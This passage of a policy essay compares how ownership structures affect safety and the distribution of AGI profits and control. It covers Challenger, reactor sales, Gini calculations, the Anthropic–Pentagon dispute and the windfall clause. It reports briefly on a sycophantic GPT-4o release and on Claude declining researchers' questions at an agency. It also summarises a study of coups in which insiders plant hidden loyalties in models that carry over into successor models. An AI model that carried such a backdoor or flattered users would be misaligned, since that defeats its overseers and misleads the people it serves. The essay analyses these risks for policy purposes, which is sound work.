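Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Roger Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Boisjoly had seen more soot behind the seals after a cold launch than after a warm one, but he couldn't quantify the danger when NASA asked him to. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat", and the company reversed its advice. Lund later testified that "we had to prove to them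 that we weren't ready", whereas engineers normally had to prove that they were.

Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at NASA's Marshall center, chose not to pass the dispute up to the next level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched if they had known everything.

The United States depended on the shuttle for most of its launches, and the commission wrote that this created "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate" (reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*). NASA planned 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine in 1985 had already strained its resources.

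Some of that pressure was commercial. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA had tried to turn itself from a research agency into a "quasicompetitive business operation", and accepted that Congress had encouraged this by expecting reliable schedules and competitive prices. Challenger is therefore poor evidence that a body with nothing to sell would be as hasty as a company, but it is good evidence that a public agency without shareholders can still face deadlines and can press a private supplier to be less careful.

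One disaster can't show whether public agencies have more accidents than companies, but the problem behind this one outlasted the people involved. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises the sociologist Diane Vaughan's argument that financial strain, schedule pressure and poor communication between layers of management contributed to both the Challenger disaster and the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

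### Why the results differ

The owner's legal form explains these results less well than the conditions under which the owner worked.

| | Can the buyer judge safety? | Does an accident hurt the owner? | How strong is the outside regulator? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Poorly | Somewhat, through lawsuits and reputation | Moderate | Slightly more deaths at for-profit hospitals in older studies; mixed since |
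| Nursing homes | Poorly | Little, since payment doesn't depend on quality | Moderate | More deaths after private equity buyouts |
| Reactors | No, but the regulator can | Yes, through lost sales | Strong; it can close a plant | No measurable harm from the sales, and possibly some benefit |
| Space shuttle | NASA's engineers could, but its managers overrode doubts | Yes, severely | None that had to approve a launch | Launch despite warnings |
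| Frontier AI | For everyday faults, but rarely for danger to strangers | Partly | Strongest in the EU; weak in the United States | Too early to tell |

Unlike the other cases, Challenger shows that an owner's incentive to prevent accidents works only on dangers the owner knows about. NASA had every reason to avoid the accident, which grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years, but the people with the final say didn't hear the warnings.

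AI developers can make the same mistake. Like Boisjoly, the OpenAI testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o had a suspicion but no numbers to support it. Any developer, with or without shareholders, could require whoever wants to launch a model to prove that the launch is safe. A mission-driven board might find it easier to keep that rule under pressure, but only if it hears about doubts before the launch.

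Buyers of AI are better able to check what they are buying than the families of nursing-home patients are. Anthropic's largest customers spend enough that they could demand inspections, but they would mostly check for dangers to themselves.

The incentive that seems to have worked for reactors exists only in part for AI. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would lose more than $5 billion in revenue if it had to stop selling for a month, so it has a strong reason to avoid any fault that would lead to a shutdown. But the same loss gives it a reason not to stop voluntarily when the evidence is unclear, as in the earlier model of delay. A nuclear regulator can settle the matter by ordering the plant to close. Governments have some power to stop an AI model too, but no American agency routinely inspects AI developers as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors. Anthropic and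 OpenAI have promised to admit independent evaluators, who would do some of this inspection but could not order a shutdown.

AI models also have short lives. Hausman's explanation applies to an existing plant that should earn money for decades. A developer that expects to replace a model within a few months has less reason to pay for repairs, like the owner of a plant near closure.

### How far the comparison reaches

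None of these industries risked harm on the scale that some researchers claim AI could cause. A hospital's mistakes harm patients a few at a time, so a large enough study can detect a difference of 2%, but catastrophes are too rare to study this way. Suppose independent producers run 50 reactors for ten years. If each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe in any year, there is a 95% chance that none occurs. If independent ownership doubled that risk, the chance would still be 90%, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of which kind of owner was safer.

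Hausman got around this by counting small malfunctions, assuming that plants with more of them are more likely to have a disaster. Engineers have studied for decades how a stuck valve or a fire can lead to a meltdown. Nobody has shown that an AI developer with fewer small incidents is less likely to cause a catastrophe, and a model that behaves well in ordinary use could still help someone make a weapon.

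The comparison is most useful for AI failures that are frequent, visible and costly to the developer, such as an agent that deletes a customer's files. The reactor sales suggest that, for these failures, a company under a strong regulator can be as safe as the alternative. But in a disaster that would kill millions of people, the developer can lose no more than the company is worth, and a regulator may have no earlier accidents to learn from.

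## Which arrangement spreads power and profits most widely?

Supporters of mission-driven control say that selling AGI would make a few founders and investors immensely rich and powerful. Defenders of selling say that a single body in charge of AGI would have more power than anyone should. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because who decides what happens to the systems is separate from who gains from them. A company can spread income among millions of people by selling shares, and a charity can promise its profits to all of humanity, but in either case a few people can still keep control.

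### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom compares Gini coefficients to dispute the idea that a government project would be fairer than a company. That idea rests on the fact that every citizen has a vote, while most people own few shares or none. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone holds the same amount, to 1, where one person holds everything.

To calculate it, line everyone up from poorest to richest and plot how much of the total the poorest 10% hold, then the poorest 20%, and so on. If everyone holds the same amount, the plot is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the holdings, the further the curve sags below it. If *B* is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is:

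*G* = 1 − 2*B*

Suppose the United States nationalised AGI and gave every American an equal stake. Americans are about 4.2% of humanity, so the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The area under it is a triangle 0.042 wide and 1 high:

*B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

*G* = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958, or about 0.96

Nobody has measured the Gini coefficient of world share ownership. For world wealth it was about 0.89 in 2022, and Bostrom guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for shares, because they are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own 54% of listed American shares but only about 35% of American wealth. On these figures, a company whose shares are open to the world is slightly less unequal than an American state project.

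The result depends heavily on which country or countries own the project. If a fraction *p* of humanity shares everything equally and everyone else has nothing, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *p*.

| Who holds equal stakes | Share of humanity | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4.2% | 0.96 |
| Americans and citizens of the European Union | About 10% | 0.90 |
| Indians | About 18% | 0.82 |

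A joint American and European project would match Bostrom's lower estimate for shares. An Indian national project would easily exceed it, although more than four-fifths of humanity would get nothing. His calculation is therefore a fair objection to a purely American project but a weak one to joint ownership by many countries.

Bostrom thinks the figures understate how much more widely shares would spread the benefits than an American project would. Several governments would tax an AGI company's profits and its shareholders' income, and could spend the money on people who own no shares. If several companies competed, customers would also gain from lower prices. But a national project could also help foreigners, by selling to them at cost or paying for aid.

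He also assumes that an AGI company's owners would resemble the world's shareholders. Anthropic sold less than a tenth of its shares in its public offering, and founders, employees and earlier investors held most of the rest. Its ownership is probably more concentrated than share ownership in general.

### Counting votes instead of dollars

The comparison looks different for control, because votes can be concentrated even when profits are spread widely. Suppose one share in every thousand were one of Bostrom's Class C shares, with a thousand votes, and every other share had one vote. Class C holders would receive a thousandth of the profits but cast just over half the votes.

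Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote. Suppose that people around the world held the other 49.9% in the same proportions as they hold shares generally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.91. Seven people are too few to show up on a curve of all humanity, so the curve is the usual one for shares, scaled down to 49.9% of its height:

*G* = 1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.955

Votes in such a company would be about as unequal as stakes in the American state project. This comparison understates the inequality, because a group with 50.1% of the votes decides every ordinary vote by itself. At Anthropic, a group of at most five trustees also elects most of the board.

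Bostrom suggests that governments, religious organisations and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor and decide democratically how to vote. He notes that many investors already delegate their votes: BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage other people's money, control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. He compares such delegation to electing representatives. But people for whom a charity holds shares may be unable to dismiss it, as voters can dismiss a representative, or to move their money to another manager, as investors can.

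The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake could spread profits widely without spreading power. If that stake belonged equally to everyone alive, and the other 74% followed the world pattern of share ownership, the Gini coefficient for OpenAI's profits would be 0.74 × 0.91, or about 0.67. That is much more equal than either of Bostrom's options. In practice, nobody outside the Foundation has a claim on a particular share of the money. The Foundation's directors choose who receives grants, and the people the mission is meant to benefit don't elect those directors.

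### The danger of a single controller

A mission as broad as benefiting humanity leaves most difficult decisions open, such as whether to sell to armies, whether to obey a foreign government's censors, and how much risk to accept for a faster cure for cancer. Two sincere boards could read the same mission and make opposite choices. If several developers exist, one board's mistake affects only part of the world's AI, and its customers can go elsewhere. A board with a monopoly would impose its choices on everyone. It might also be able to change the mission, as OpenAI's nonprofit did when it dropped the word "safely".

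In September 2026, Sam Altman named concentration of power as one of two catastrophic dangers, alongside humanity losing control to AI. He wrote that if one person or company used an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone, "the results could be extremely dystopian", according to the Free Press Journal. He wanted a "narrow middle path" on which no single country or laboratory gained outsized power. Altman runs OpenAI, which benefits from a market with several sellers, so he has an interest in this conclusion. His warning would apply just as much to OpenAI if it got far enough ahead.

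Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the most extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the help of many others, including soldiers, officials and police, any of whom might refuse. AI systems that could do this work would remove that check. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways it could happen:

- The head of a government or a company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
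- Someone inside a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a model. The loyalty could survive in later models that it helps to train, and come into effect after an army has started using them.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

People could use advanced AI to seize power illegally whether a company, a charity or a state agency controls it. The danger depends on who can give the systems orders and who would notice misuse, so distributing shares widely offers little protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against helping anyone seize power illegally, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the strongest capabilities among several groups that can check one another.

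The case for sharing AI capabilities is an argument against concentrating development in a single project of any kind. It also counts against keeping the best systems off the market, because that gives the developer the exclusive access that sharing is meant to prevent.

But spreading the capabilities also carries risks. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that once hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos reach rival developers and then open models, a smaller group could disrupt a country at a critical moment. A coup might then need fewer people, even though no one had a monopoly on these abilities. Selling to institutions that check one another, such as courts, legislatures and the press, would give some protection without giving everyone the same tools.

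Critics of the market can also reply that a few sellers hardly spread power widely. American competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. Five equal sellers would score 5 × 20², or 2,000. The chief executives of so few companies could agree on what everyone else may use, and they would have to do something similar to slow down together.

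Still, five sellers are safer than one in an important way, because if one seller refuses a legitimate customer or serves a dangerous one, the others need not do the same. The United States government depended on having other sellers when it quarrelled with Anthropic in 2026.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. In later negotiations, Anthropic asked that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, for which it thought current models were too unreliable. The department insisted on "any lawful use", and the talks failed.

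On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Defense Department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions.

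| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and Trump's order for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: struck down the designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | September 25: upheld the designation by two votes to one |
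| Reason | The government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights | The department reasonably feared that Claude might fail it during an operation |

In California, Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record "slim". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Washington judges relied on two incidents: at one agency Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting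 judge thought this law, like the other one, required a malicious motive.

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. It can't bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business, and other federal agencies may still buy Claude.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably rehear the case.

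Anthropic had little power over the state as a seller. By May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal couldn't deprive the military of AI. If Anthropic had been the only developer, its terms of use would have become limits on national defence that no voter had approved. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, presents the government's side, arguing that a company may decline government business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses".

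The state's power as a buyer was also limited. The $200 million contract was less than 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $14 billion in February and had passed $47 billion by May. Anthropic told the court that it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in other contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but it could still afford to refuse. A laboratory that depended on public money could not have refused, and a state-owned project would have had no separate company to object. This is good evidence that selling to many customers makes it easier for a company to refuse the state, which is an advantage apart from profit.

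The government has more power as a regulator. In June, its export controls barred only foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic shut off both models for every customer until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted those limits, it may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to letting Anthropic interpret and enforce them. The wording of the contracts could also explain why the Pentagon treated the two companies differently.

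### Sharing an enormous profit

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to spread the profits without changing who owns the companies. AI developers would promise now to give away part of any future profits far larger than any company has ever earned. The percentage they give would rise with their profits, measured as a share of the world economy. Companies might sign because the promise costs almost nothing unless they earn such profits, and it could immediately win them goodwill from employees and the public.

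Take a world economy of $100 trillion and the following rates, chosen for illustration:

- nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world economy ($100 billion)
- 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% ($100 billion to $1 trillion)
- 20% on profits between 1% and 10% ($1 trillion to $10 trillion)
- 50% on anything above 10%

A company with annual profits of $3 trillion would owe 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $2 trillion, which comes to $409 billion. Divided equally, that is about $50 for every person in the world.

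The next table compares the clause with America's 21% federal tax on company profits and with a charity that owns 26% of the company. It treats each separately and assumes the company pays out all its profits.

| Annual profit | Windfall clause | 21% profits tax | Charity with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $42 billion | $52 billion |
| $3,000 billion | $409 billion | $630 billion | $780 billion |
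| $20,000 billion | $6,809 billion | $4,200 billion | $5,200 billion |

With these rates, the clause raises very little from a company that is just very successful, and the most from one that takes over a fifth of the world economy. OpenAI's profit cap worked similarly, with a top rate of 100%, and OpenAI abandoned it once investors could buy uncapped shares in rivals. A clause with lower rates would deter investors less, but a company close to owing trillions would have a strong reason to renegotiate or to move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed.

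A tax is harder to escape because it applies to every company in the country, whether or not the company agreed to it. But the American government would probably spend most of the revenue from an American tax on Americans. Congress could also lower the rate, especially if an AGI company had become rich enough to influence elections. A charitable stake can benefit people anywhere and pays out from the first dividend, but the charity's wealth depends on the company it may need to restrain.

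All three leave open who decides how to spend the money. A windfall clause might pay into a fund with its own trustees, who would need the same outside checks as the directors of a mission-driven laboratory.

Bostrom considers the possibility that AGI will create so much wealth that even a tiny share would satisfy almost any personal need. One moderately generous owner could then provide for everyone by giving away a thousandth of a vast fortune. He doubts that people should rely on this, because owners' generosity may not last and many people care about having as much as others. The argument also doesn't apply to control of AI. A government could correct an unfair division of profits later with a new tax, but only if the people who control the most capable systems can't stop it.
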